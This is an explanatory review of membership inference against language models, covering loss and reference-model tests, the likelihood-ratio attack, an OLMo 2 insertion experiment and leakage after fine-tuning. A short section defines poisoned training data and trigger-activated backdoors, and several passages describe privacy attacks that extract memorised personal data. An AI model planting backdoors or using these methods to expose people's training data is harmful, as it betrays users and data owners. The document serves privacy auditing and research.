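# Membership inference against fine-tuned language models, and how planted or poisoned training data is detected

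## What membership inference is and how it is measured

Membership inference is the task of deciding, from a model's responses alone, whether a particular text was in its training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The problem comes from genomics. Wu and Cao recount in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) that Homer and colleagues showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a given genome was in the data used to compute them. A trained model is also a kind of summary of its training data, and it can leak information about that data in a similar way.

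Three kinds of people might want to know whether particular data was used to train a model. The first is an outsider after private information. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that sets medicine doses for patients with some disease. Anyone who can confirm that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has the disease. In the JetBrains post *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks*, the outsider has only API access to a chatbot, meaning the ability to send it queries from a program. The second is someone who planted a text where a developer might collect it and wants to know whether the model learned it. The third is an owner, perhaps a publisher with a paywall, who suspects a company of training on their work without a licence. All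 three can use the same statistics, but an owner who accuses a company needs to be right, while an outsider may be content with a good guess.

### Tokens, loss and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to compute with, practitioners add logarithms instead. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a text of *n* tokens is the average of these values with the sign reversed:

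loss = −(1/*n*) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token *n*)]

A low loss means that the model predicted the text well. (Some papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.)

Membership leaves a trace because training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss on the training texts. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues observe in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that the ideal solution to this objective would be to memorise which token follows every passage in the training set. Large models stay far from that ideal. Pre-training, the long first stage that produces a base model, runs over an enormous general collection of text, often passing over each document only once. Even GPT-2, the OpenAI model they studied, which went through its 40 gigabytes of web text about twelve times, had a loss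 on its training data only about 10% below its loss on unseen text.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, often private dataset, often for several passes. Each occurrence of a text during training is one exposure. The developer may update all the weights (full fine-tuning) or freeze them and train only small added matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). Either way, each text makes up a larger share of the training data than in pretraining, which JetBrains gives as the reason fine-tuned models leak more than base models.

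### The loss test and the need for a reference

The simplest test flags a text as a member if its loss is below some threshold. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) used the model's average training loss as the threshold. Developers often publish this figure, so the attacker needed only one query per candidate. They also studied a variant in which the attacker answers "non-member" with a probability proportional to the loss. They defined the attacker's advantage as the rate of correct member calls minus the rate of false ones, and proved that for this variant it equals the gap between the model's loss on unseen data and on training data, divided by the largest possible loss. Overfitting is therefore sufficient for leakage, but it isn't necessary. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a training procedure that adds extra records, generated with a secret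 key, to the training data. Anyone with the key could identify members almost perfectly in the larger image classifiers they trained, and the procedure lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points.

The loss test can wrongly flag text that is easy for any model to predict. GPT-2 assigned high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to one phrase repeated many times, whether or not the exact passage was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues encountered this problem when they generated text from GPT-2 and tried to pick out the passages it had memorised. Of 100 candidates they selected for low perplexity, 9 were memorised. When they instead selected passages that GPT-2 assigned high probability but an ordinary file compressor could not shrink much, the count rose to 59.

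The compressor served there as a crude reference. A reference model, which is a model that did not train on the text, gives a better estimate of how predictable the text is without that training. The following example uses two invented texts of three words each and treats each word as one token.

| Text | Target model: probabilities | Loss | Reference model: probabilities | Loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
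| ready steady go | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Walter owes Ingrid | 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

A loss test would pick the starter's call because its loss is much lower. Comparing the target with a reference model points to the note about Walter's debt instead. The probabilities in the note multiply to 0.005 under the target model and 0.00005 under the reference, a ratio of 100, while the ratio for the starter's call is 1. Wu and Cao give this ratio as the basic score for text, but warn that the reference must closely resemble the target and yet have trained on largely separate data. Outsiders may find such a model hard to get. If the reference is just a worse model, a great many non-members will look like members.

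### From shadow models to the likelihood ratio

Shokri and colleagues had earlier used comparison models in a more laborious way. They trained "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target. Because they had chosen each shadow model's training data, they could label its outputs "in" or "out" and train a second program to tell the two apart. They then applied that program to the target. Against classifiers built from 10,000 shopping records, the median accuracy was 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's. Guessing would have scored 50%, because the researchers tested on equal numbers of members and non-members.

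The single-query attack of Yeom and colleagues came surprisingly close to the shadow-model method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Of the items it flagged, 69% were members, against 72 to 74% for the shadow-model method, and both methods caught over 99% of members. On these figures alone, the extra computation for shadow models seemed to bring very little benefit.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that such averages hide whether an attack can reliably identify members. They ran the loss test on a well-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member. The loss test is therefore good at ruling out membership but close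 to useless for establishing it, which is what an accuser would need to do.

Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), treats each candidate separately:

1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the candidate in the training data and half without.
2. Record the probability that each shadow model gives to the candidate's correct answer, rescaled so that the values roughly follow a bell curve.
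3. Fit one bell curve to the "in" values and another to the "out" values.
4. Query the target model, and divide the height of the "in" curve at the observed value by the height of the "out" curve.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-positive rate can detect more members than a threshold on such a ratio, provided that the two distributions are the true ones, but here they are estimates. The practical benefit is that each candidate is judged by its own standard. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) likewise credits per-sample calibration with a large improvement over a single global threshold.

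On text, the likelihood-ratio attack improved modestly on the loss test. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 passes over half of a set of one million sentences. When each attack was set to wrongly flag one non-member in a thousand, the loss test caught 0.1% of members, no better than flagging at random, and the likelihood-ratio attack caught 1.4%. The likelihood-ratio attack needed 256 shadow models. Newer attacks on fine-tuned models avoid these by using the original base model as their only reference.

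### Reading the score

Every membership inference test gives a text a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the text counts as a member. A lower threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of members caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged. Carlini and colleagues called for a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

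The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises an attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It can mislead badly when the question is whether one particular record was in the training data. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) compared a plain global threshold with a variant of the likelihood-ratio attack that needs less compute, using CIFAR-10 classifiers. The global threshold had the higher AUC, 0.60 against 0.56, but at 0.1% false positives it caught only 0.1% of members, while the other attack caught 3.3%. AUC is more informative about many documents together, because a collection-level test pools weak evidence from every document and can use an average advantage too small to settle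 whether any one of them was a member.

Neither number tells an investigator how far to trust a flag, because that depends on how many of the candidates were members to begin with. Suppose that an owner holds 1,000 candidate documents and that 50 of them are in fact members. At a 1% false-positive rate, a test wrongly flags 1% of the 950 non-members, or 9.5 documents on average. If the test catches 50% of members, it also flags 25 true ones, and 72% of all its flags are right. If it catches 4%, it flags 2 true members beside the same 9.5 false alarms, and only 17% of its flags are right. In general, if π is the share of members among the candidates, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate,

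share of flags that are right = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

On a balanced set, where 500 of the 1,000 are members, the weaker test yields 20 true flags and 5 false ones. The share of flags that are correct rises to 80%, although the test itself is no better. Balanced experiments therefore overstate how often a method's flags will be correct in actual use, where members are scarce.

Jebreel and colleagues measured the effect on image classifiers whose developers had taken ordinary precautions against overfitting. The likelihood-ratio attack's flags were correct 91% of the time when 10% of the candidates were members, and 67% of the time when 1% were. Part of the loss came from the threshold, which an attacker has to set using shadow models. A threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.001% gave an average of 0.033% on the target models. These percentages may not carry over to language models,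 but the difficulty of setting the threshold surely does, since an outsider usually can't check the false-positive rate on a target language model either.

### Membership is not extraction

A membership test requires the investigator to have the text already, whereas extraction gets the model to produce it. The two are easily confused because both depend on memorisation, which is what a model retains of particular training texts beyond general patterns. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues used membership tests to filter generated passages in an extraction attack. Of 1,800 passages the tests selected, 604 contained memorised training text, and one gave a private individual's name, address and telephone number.

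A membership test can detect that a text was in a model's training data even when the model is very unlikely to recite it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied the likelihood-ratio attack to a model of 140 million parameters trained for one pass over about 7 million texts. Of the 1,000 candidates with the highest scores, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The paper then used the first 50 tokens of each member as a prompt and computed the probability of the next 50. None of the 713 was extractable with any meaningful probability. Even for the most extractable one, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the continuation. Failing to make a model recite a document is therefore poor evidence that the document was absent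 from training, and a positive membership test does little to show that users will ever see the document in the model's output.

### Terms for planted text

A planted document is a text that someone puts where a developer may collect it for training, to affect or test the resulting model. Poisoned data are planted documents meant to change the model's behavior. The change may show in ordinary use, for example as worse answers on some subject, or it may stay hidden.

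A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, often a rare phrase. On other inputs the model behaves much as it would have without the poison, so routine testing can easily miss the backdoor. Poisoned documents typically pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns this association during training.

A canary is a random text planted in training data to measure what a model retains, not to change its behaviour. The planter picks it at random from a set of equally likely alternatives and keeps the unused ones for comparison. The planter can then calculate how often a test would wrongly flag a model that never trained on the canary, and so can offer what researchers call a training data proof.

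## What a single exposure leaves in a base model: the OLMo 2 experiment

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether membership inference works on base models. The results of several early tests seemed strong, but researchers later traced much of that success to how the experimenters had chosen members and non-members.

The best-known case is WikiMIA, a benchmark whose members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and whose non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. A model trained between those dates can have only the older pages in its training data. But old and new pages also differ in subject matter, so a test can separate them without finding any trace of training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed this with tests that never query a model. One flagged a page as a member if it mentioned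 no date from 2023 or later, and caught 52% of members at a 5% false positive rate. A classifier that only counted words caught 94.7%, while the best published attack, which did query the model, had caught 43.2%. Tests like these beat the published attacks on all eight benchmarks in the paper, including some whose designers had worked to remove such differences. On a set of arXiv papers, for example, guessing "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later caught 10.6% of members with no false positives.

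With fairer comparisons, the attacks mostly failed. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a public training set. They drew members from the training portion of that dataset and non-members from its test portion. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except code from GitHub. When they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the best attack's AUC on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80, although the model had not changed. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded that Min-K%, a popular attack that scores a text by its least probable tokens, had been separating texts by period rather than by membership.

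Duan and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to training for only a single pass over an enormous dataset, and partly to wording that non-members share with members. In the average arXiv non-member, 39% of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

Newer benchmarks match members and non-members more closely. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares text used in training just before a saved checkpoint with text used just after it. The two sets are similar because developers shuffle the data before training begins, but only the earlier text has influenced the checkpoint. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5. Attacks did somewhat better on the OLMo 2 models in *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), where the best had an average AUC of 0.68. The researchers matched members and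 non-members on text quality, date and vocabulary where they could. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, some attacks' AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 by which the best average exceeded chance.

### The strongest attack on models trained from scratch

A failed attack may mean that training left no trace, or that the attack was too weak to detect one. Hayes and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by running the likelihood-ratio attack with reference models that outsiders can rarely afford to train. They pre-trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models in most of their attacks.

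The attack clearly beat guessing, but not by much. With one pass over the amount of data that a standard scaling rule recommends, its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the billion-parameter model was 0.553. The attack did better when the researchers departed from normal practice and trained for more than one pass. For a model with 44 million parameters, two passes over half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it. Ten passes raised the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 to 0.797.

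Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the attack would classify a text the same way if the randomness in training had turned out slightly differently. For many texts, the decision depended so heavily on this randomness that it was statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. Some of the attack's correct answers were therefore luck, which the AUC does not show.

### Repeating an official training stage

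These experiments did not show how much one real document changes a model built with a developer's full training recipe. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, measured this directly using OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2 trained the model on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. During that stage, the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, falls steadily to zero.

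AI2 has released the data, the code, the model as it stood before mid-training, and the random seed that fixes the order of the data. Banaei and colleagues could therefore repeat the whole stage and change only what they wanted to change:

1. They collected documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. For those meant to be new to the model, they searched AI2's training data for shared passages of 40 words or more, and removed 156 candidates.
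2. They sorted documents of similar length from the same source by how well the earlier model already predicted them, and paired neighbours. This gave 7,814 pairs.
3. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document to insert and which to hold out.
4. They ran the official stage again with the chosen documents in place of 24,081 of its 12.2 million chunks of text, or 0.2%.
5. They compared the resulting model with the one AI2 had released from the same seed.

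AI2's model is a near-perfect counterfactual, meaning a picture of what the new model would have been without the inserted documents. Both runs began from the same weights and took the same data in the same order everywhere else. Some technical differences remained, since AI2 had used 256 processors and the KTH group 16, with different software settings. Random variation between official runs is small, however. On text that nobody had inserted, two AI2 runs with different data orders differed by an average of only 0.0001 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithms are natural ones.)

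The researchers defined a document's gain as its average log-probability per token under the new model, minus the same figure under AI2's model. The effect of membership is then a difference between two gains:

effect = gain of the inserted document − gain of its held-out partner

The partner was necessary because documents that the researchers never inserted also gained. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, Wikipedia pages 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066. Inserting an arXiv paper once added only another 0.0232. About nine-tenths of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so the new model had most likely become better at predicting arXiv papers in general. An investigator who compared the two models on one suspect arXiv paper, without similar papers known to be non-members, would mostly measure this general improvement.

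### A clear average, but few members caught

The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. One exposure raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. To test whether chance could explain the average, the researchers randomly reassigned which document in each pair counted as inserted. None of 100,000 reassignments produced an average as large as the real one.

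The same measurements were poor at identifying individual documents. With AI2's run as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767, but the test identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate and 0.19% at a 0.1% rate.

Both figures are true because a small upward shift in all the members' scores puts a member above a random non-member about three-quarters of the time, but seldom above 99% of non-members. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.767 would put the average member about one standard deviation above the average non-member. The threshold that 99% of non-members fall below would be 2.3 standard deviations above the average non-member, so only about 10% of members would exceed it.

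The real figure was lower still, largely because of the general improvement on arXiv papers. Non-members from arXiv had the highest scores, so they set the threshold that Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts also had to exceed. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised the share of members detected from 3.8% to 16.5%. Token standardisation, which divides a document's score by an estimate of how noisy its token-by-token differences are, raised the share to 8.8% with a single threshold. The two changes together raised it to 31.4%.

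With separate thresholds and no standardisation, the test caught 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The average effect of insertion was almost the same for both (0.0251 and 0.0232 nats per token), but the papers' scores varied more from one document to the next, which made the effect harder to detect. For papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 on the first 16 tokens to 0.726 on the first 4,096, and the rest of the paper added almost nothing.

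If 5% of the candidates are members, only 17% of the basic test's flags at this threshold are correct. If 0.2% are members, which is roughly the share of chunks the researchers replaced, only 0.8% of the flags are correct. Standardisation did not make the test usable here. In a pool where half the documents were members, a procedure meant to keep wrong accusations to about 5% identified only 54 of the 4,832 members. Where members made up 5% of the pool or less, it identified almost none.

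No real investigator would have the exact counterfactual, so Banaei and colleagues repeated the test with weaker references:

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Matched pairs needed for a collection-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2's run with the same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| AI2's run with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The model before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
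| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not given |

The run with another seed did nearly as well as the exact counterfactual. It approximates a reference that an investigator could train from the published recipe, but AI2's run had the advantage of using exactly the same data, which an outsider may be unable to reassemble. Without a reference, the best statistic reached an AUC of only 0.566.

These figures largely settle the old dispute. A single exposure leaves a trace in a base model, but tests without a reference mostly measure how hard a text is to predict, and they do poorly when members and non-members are equally hard to predict. Differences in difficulty may also explain part of the higher AUC in OLMo-Detect, since Shi and colleagues did not match their documents on difficulty.

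### Why thirteen pairs are enough

A test on a collection of documents can succeed where a test on one document fails, because averaging partly cancels out the differences between documents.

In the KTH data, the average effect was 0.0221 nats per token and the standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309. For a single pair, the effect is therefore about 0.71 standard deviations, which ordinary variation can easily hide. Averaging *n* independent pairs leaves the expected effect unchanged but divides the random variation by √*n*, so the ratio grows to 0.71√*n*. To keep false alarms at 5%, the average has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass that mark 80% of the time, its expected value has to be another 0.84 above it. The number of pairs needed is

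*n* = [(1.645 + 0.84) / 0.71]² ≈ 12.3

or 13 in whole pairs. Banaei and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their results, and the test succeeded in 81% of draws. With token standardisation, seven pairs were enough. A false-alarm rate of 5% would be too high for a serious accusation, but the same formula gives only about 31 pairs for a rate of one in a thousand.

Averaging removes random variation but not a systematic difference between the suspect documents and the comparison documents. The researchers showed this by testing sets of 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted, using StackExchange posts as the non-members. The test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials, and more documents would only have made the wrong result look more certain. WikiMIA has the same problem at the level of individual documents.

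Other researchers had already proposed pooling evidence. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) combined weak evidence from paragraphs into tests of documents and whole datasets, and reported success on both base and fine-tuned models. The method in *LLM Dataset Inference* compares suspect documents with held-out ones and assumes that both come from the same distribution. Meeting this assumption is probably the hardest part of a real audit. The KTH group guaranteed it with a coin flip, but a publisher who wants to test a website needs comparable articles that no crawler could have collected. Unpublished drafts are one option, but they may differ from finished articles in ways that the test would detect.

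### Repeated exposures

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers as many as 32 times. The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, reaching 0.73 nats per token at 32. Detection of individual papers improved quickly as well:

| Exposures | Average effect (nats per token) | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
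| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The test therefore began to catch most members somewhere between four and eight exposures. The percentages are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level above one exposure and one or two non-members determined the threshold. Repetition also matters for fine-tuning, which makes several passes over the same data.

A study of ordinary repetition on the web seems at first to contradict this. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) counted exact copies of sentences from six novels in OLMo 2's pre-training data. The loss test did no better on sentences with 100 to 999 copies (AUC 0.57) than on those with fewer than 10 (AUC 0.66). It reached a high AUC, 0.83, only on famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. The choice of non-members mattered here too. The 0.83 came from comparing the famous lines with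 versions in which a word or two was changed, and the AUC rose to 0.94 when Nik Khah used newly written sentences instead.

Nik Khah tested sentences of 10 to 16 words using loss alone, so differences in difficulty could easily hide the effect of copies. The KTH group tested much longer documents and removed most of those differences by using a reference model and matched partners. Nik Khah also held the sentence fixed and checked whether OLMo 2 predicted it better than a Pythia model did when OLMo 2's data contained relatively more copies of it. The correlation had the expected sign but was only −0.08. Repetition in pre-training data evidently leaves a trace, but an investigator with only a short sentence and its loss will rarely be able to use it.

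### Forgetting during the run

Banaei and colleagues scored the inserted documents at 24 checkpoints during mid-training and found that the model had forgotten some of what it learned from them. Even so, at the end of mid-training, documents inserted early were about as easy to detect as those inserted late.

Each document's log-probability jumped after its insertion and then declined as training continued. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the run's 23,852 updates, the increase peaked at 0.0843 nats per token, and 21% of that peak remained at the end of training. For those inserted after update 20,000, the peak was 0.0217, and 82% of it remained. Multiplying the peak by the remaining share gives a final increase of about 0.018 nats per token in both cases. Early documents had a larger initial effect because the learning rate was still high, but more training followed to reduce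 it. The remaining shares are upper limits, since the first checkpoint after an insertion came 495 updates later on average and would have missed the true peak.

The balance depends on how AI2 lowered the learning rate, so other training runs may not show it. Hayes and colleagues found that, in their own models, texts from late in training tended to be easier to identify. When a planted document is collected could therefore matter, but the person who planted it cannot control the timing and usually cannot find it out.

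### What survives post-training

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. For OLMo 2, this starts with training on example answers, continues with pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Banaei and colleagues post-trained both their model and AI2's with the same recipe, data and seeds.

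The average effect fell to 70% of its original size after the example answers, recovered to 90% after the preference pairs, and was at 89% after reinforcement learning. The AUC fell further, from 0.767 to 0.697, because scores had become more spread out. By the formula above, a collection-level test would need about 21 pairs instead of 13. Post-training also changed which documents were easier to detect. The AUC for StackExchange posts dropped from 0.962 to 0.745, while for full arXiv papers it rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. A developer can't rely on ordinary post-training to remove evidence of membership, at least when an investigator can obtain token log-probabilities and has a comparable reference model.

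### How far the result carries

The experiment covers one small model and one late stage of its training. A document seen early in pre-training would have been followed by trillions more tokens, and the KTH group could not afford to repeat that stage. Larger models might retain more of each document, but the evidence is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off at 32 billion.

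Some features of the design probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. Every inserted document began at the start of a 4,096-token training window, where the researchers later began scoring it, whereas ordinary documents can begin anywhere in a window. The researchers also scored the same version of each text they had inserted. When they trained on the LaTeX source of some papers and scored text taken from the PDFs, only about 35% of the effect remained. An owner whose copy is formatted differently from the one a crawler collected could therefore lose much of the evidence.

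Banaei and colleagues chose the basic comparison with a reference model before the experiment. They added the standardised score, the separate thresholds, the collection-level tests and the analyses of forgetting and post-training later, as exploratory work. The average effect of one exposure is therefore their firmest result. The figure of 13 pairs is best taken as what is possible when the comparison documents and the reference model are almost ideal.

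## The same model before and after fine-tuning

Membership tests that barely work on a base model often work well after fine-tuning. The clearest measurements are in *SOFT* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which ran the same tests on Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B before and after fine-tuning. The texts came from six sources in the Pile, a public collection of training data. For each source, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 texts for three passes, updating all of its weights, and used another 1,000 texts from the same source as non-members.

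The table gives the AUC for two of their tests. The reference test divides the model's loss on a text by the loss of OpenLLaMA-7B, a separately trained open model. The last column is a control computed without querying the model.

| Source | Loss test, before | Loss test, after | Reference test, before | Reference test, after | Word-count control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.508 | 0.822 | 0.493 | 0.952 | 0.504 |
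| PubMed | 0.478 | 0.895 | 0.503 | 0.947 | 0.513 |
| Hacker News | 0.498 | 0.900 | 0.462 | 0.943 | 0.529 |
| Wikipedia | 0.501 | 0.936 | 0.488 | 0.944 | 0.501 |
| Web pages | 0.502 | 0.887 | 0.510 | 0.949 | 0.483 |
| GitHub code | 0.653 | 0.846 | 0.507 | 0.955 | 0.701 |

The change is even larger at a strict threshold. On arXiv papers, the reference test identified 0.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate before fine-tuning and 89.2% afterwards. These percentages are rough because there were only 1,000 non-members, so ten texts determine the threshold. Even so, a flag would be much more reliable on the fine-tuned model than on a base model. If 5% of the candidates were members, about 82% of the flags would be correct, compared with 17% for the basic test in the OLMo 2 experiment.

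The loss test still misclassified easy texts as memorised and was much less reliable at the same threshold. After fine-tuning, it identified 62% of members on Wikipedia but only 13% on arXiv papers and on web pages.

### The word-count control

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate members from non-members using only the words in each text, to check for the kind of difference that undermined WikiMIA. If the classifier scores well above 0.5, the results of other tests may reflect the same difference in vocabulary.

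On five of the six sources it scored between 0.483 and 0.529, which is close to guessing. The scores before fine-tuning serve as a second control. The model had not yet been fine-tuned on the 1,000 members, so a successful test would have indicated some other difference between the groups. Neither the loss test nor the reference test found one outside GitHub. The controls aren't perfect, because a combined test, which trains a classifier on twelve different scores, reached 0.673 on web pages before fine-tuning.

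GitHub failed the control with a score of 0.701, and the loss test had an AUC of 0.653 on GitHub data before any fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to code repeating the same functions and libraries, but shared material should make members and non-members harder to separate. A more likely cause is the split, which they reused from Duan and colleagues. It excludes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data, and with code this may leave an unusual set of files.

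The GitHub figures for the loss test therefore overstate the effect of fine-tuning. The reference test is easier to interpret because it scored 0.507 before fine-tuning. Both models presumably had low loss on the same files, and dividing one loss by the other removed most of the difference between files.

### Repeated passes

Four differences between pre-training and fine-tuning could explain the rise: repeated passes over the data, a small dataset, little training afterward, and a public base model to compare against. Researchers have tested each in some form, but not all four in one experiment, so their relative importance is unknown.

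The most direct evidence comes from testing a model after repeated passes over its training data. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, on news articles from the XSum collection. After each of three passes, they tested the model with an attack that compares it with its base model token by token. Between the first and third passes, the AUC rose from 0.895 to 0.957, and the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from 54.1% to 90.2%. The model, texts and test stayed the same, so the additional training must have caused the increase. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for ten passes, and the best AUC came close to 1 for some of them.

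Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the test identified more than half of the members after one pass of fine-tuning. After a single exposure during OLMo 2's mid-training, a test with an almost ideal reference identified only 3.8% of members. The two experiments used different models, texts and tests, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a single exposure leaves a stronger trace in fine-tuning than in pre-training.

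### A small dataset

Ilić and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-1.5B on 10,000 to 250,000 Wikipedia texts. The AUC of their attack fell from 0.870 with 10,000 texts to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. The AUC from simply comparing the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's fell from 0.684 to 0.595 over the same range. In *PrivAuditor*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found that leakage fell when they fine-tuned on more of a dataset.

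These experiments isolate the effect of dataset size but do not explain it. At the batch size Ilić and colleagues list, 16 sequences, three passes over 10,000 texts take 1,875 updates and three passes over 250,000 take 46,875. The model sees each text three times in both runs, but in the larger run each text has a smaller share of the updates, and more training on other texts follows each exposure. Either difference could weaken the trace a text leaves. Training on a larger dataset also improves the model's predictions on similar text in general, which lowers the loss on non-members too.

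Batch size gives some separate evidence that a text's share of an update matters. The optimiser averages over all the texts in a batch, so each text has less influence when the batch is larger. Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (*SoK*, 2024) fine-tuned classifiers on tweets and film reviews and found that larger batches gave good protection against membership inference. Each update in OLMo 2's mid-training covered about 512 chunks of text, compared with 16 sequences in the JetBrains runs. This may partly explain why a single exposure leaves so much less trace in a base model, but no experiment has shown this directly.

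### Little later training

Fine-tuning, unlike pre-training, usually ends soon after the model has seen a given text, which leaves less time for forgetting.

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on the order of training data. The researchers divided the fine-tuning data into ten equal parts and presented them in the same order in every pass, with a fixed learning rate. Texts in later parts were more vulnerable to membership inference than those in earlier parts. The model was trained on every text the same number of times, so position in the sequence is the most likely cause.

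The pattern changed when the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, rising to a peak and then declining. Vulnerability kept rising for a while after the peak, because the texts were more recent and the learning rate was still high. It then dropped sharply, because the last updates were too small for the model to memorise much. A text at the end of a fine-tuning run is therefore not always the easiest to detect. In OLMo 2's mid-training, the effects of recency and the falling learning rate roughly cancelled out.

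The order experiment shows that later training weakens the trace within a fine-tuning run. This suggests that the same process explains much of the difference between base and fine-tuned models. Testing this directly would require training a fine-tuned model further on a very large amount of unrelated text and measuring how quickly the evidence disappears. OLMo 2's post-training left most of the effect in place, but it was short compared with pre-training, so this result is only a hint.

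### A public base model to compare against

An investigator who tests a fine-tuned model can often download the base model that its developer started from and use it as the reference.

This does not change what the fine-tuned model has memorised, only how easily a test can detect it. Experimenters can isolate the benefit by testing the same fine-tuned model with different references. On fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and XSum, Ilić and colleagues found that the loss test had an AUC of 0.742, and that subtracting the loss from that of the base model raised it to 0.961. With their own attack on GPT-2-XL, they compared several references:

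| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| The base model, GPT-2-XL | 0.895 |
| GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text | 0.864 |
| DistilGPT-2, a much smaller model | 0.789 |
| GPT-2-XL with random weights | 0.591 |

Ran and colleagues also found that the base model was generally a better reference than models they had fine-tuned on similar news or on text that the target model had generated.

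The OLMo 2 checkpoint from before mid-training was a poor reference, because training on 50 billion tokens of other text had since changed the model's predictions in many ways. A base model and its fine-tuned version differ only by the fine-tuning, so more of the difference between their predictions on a fine-tuning example comes from memorisation.

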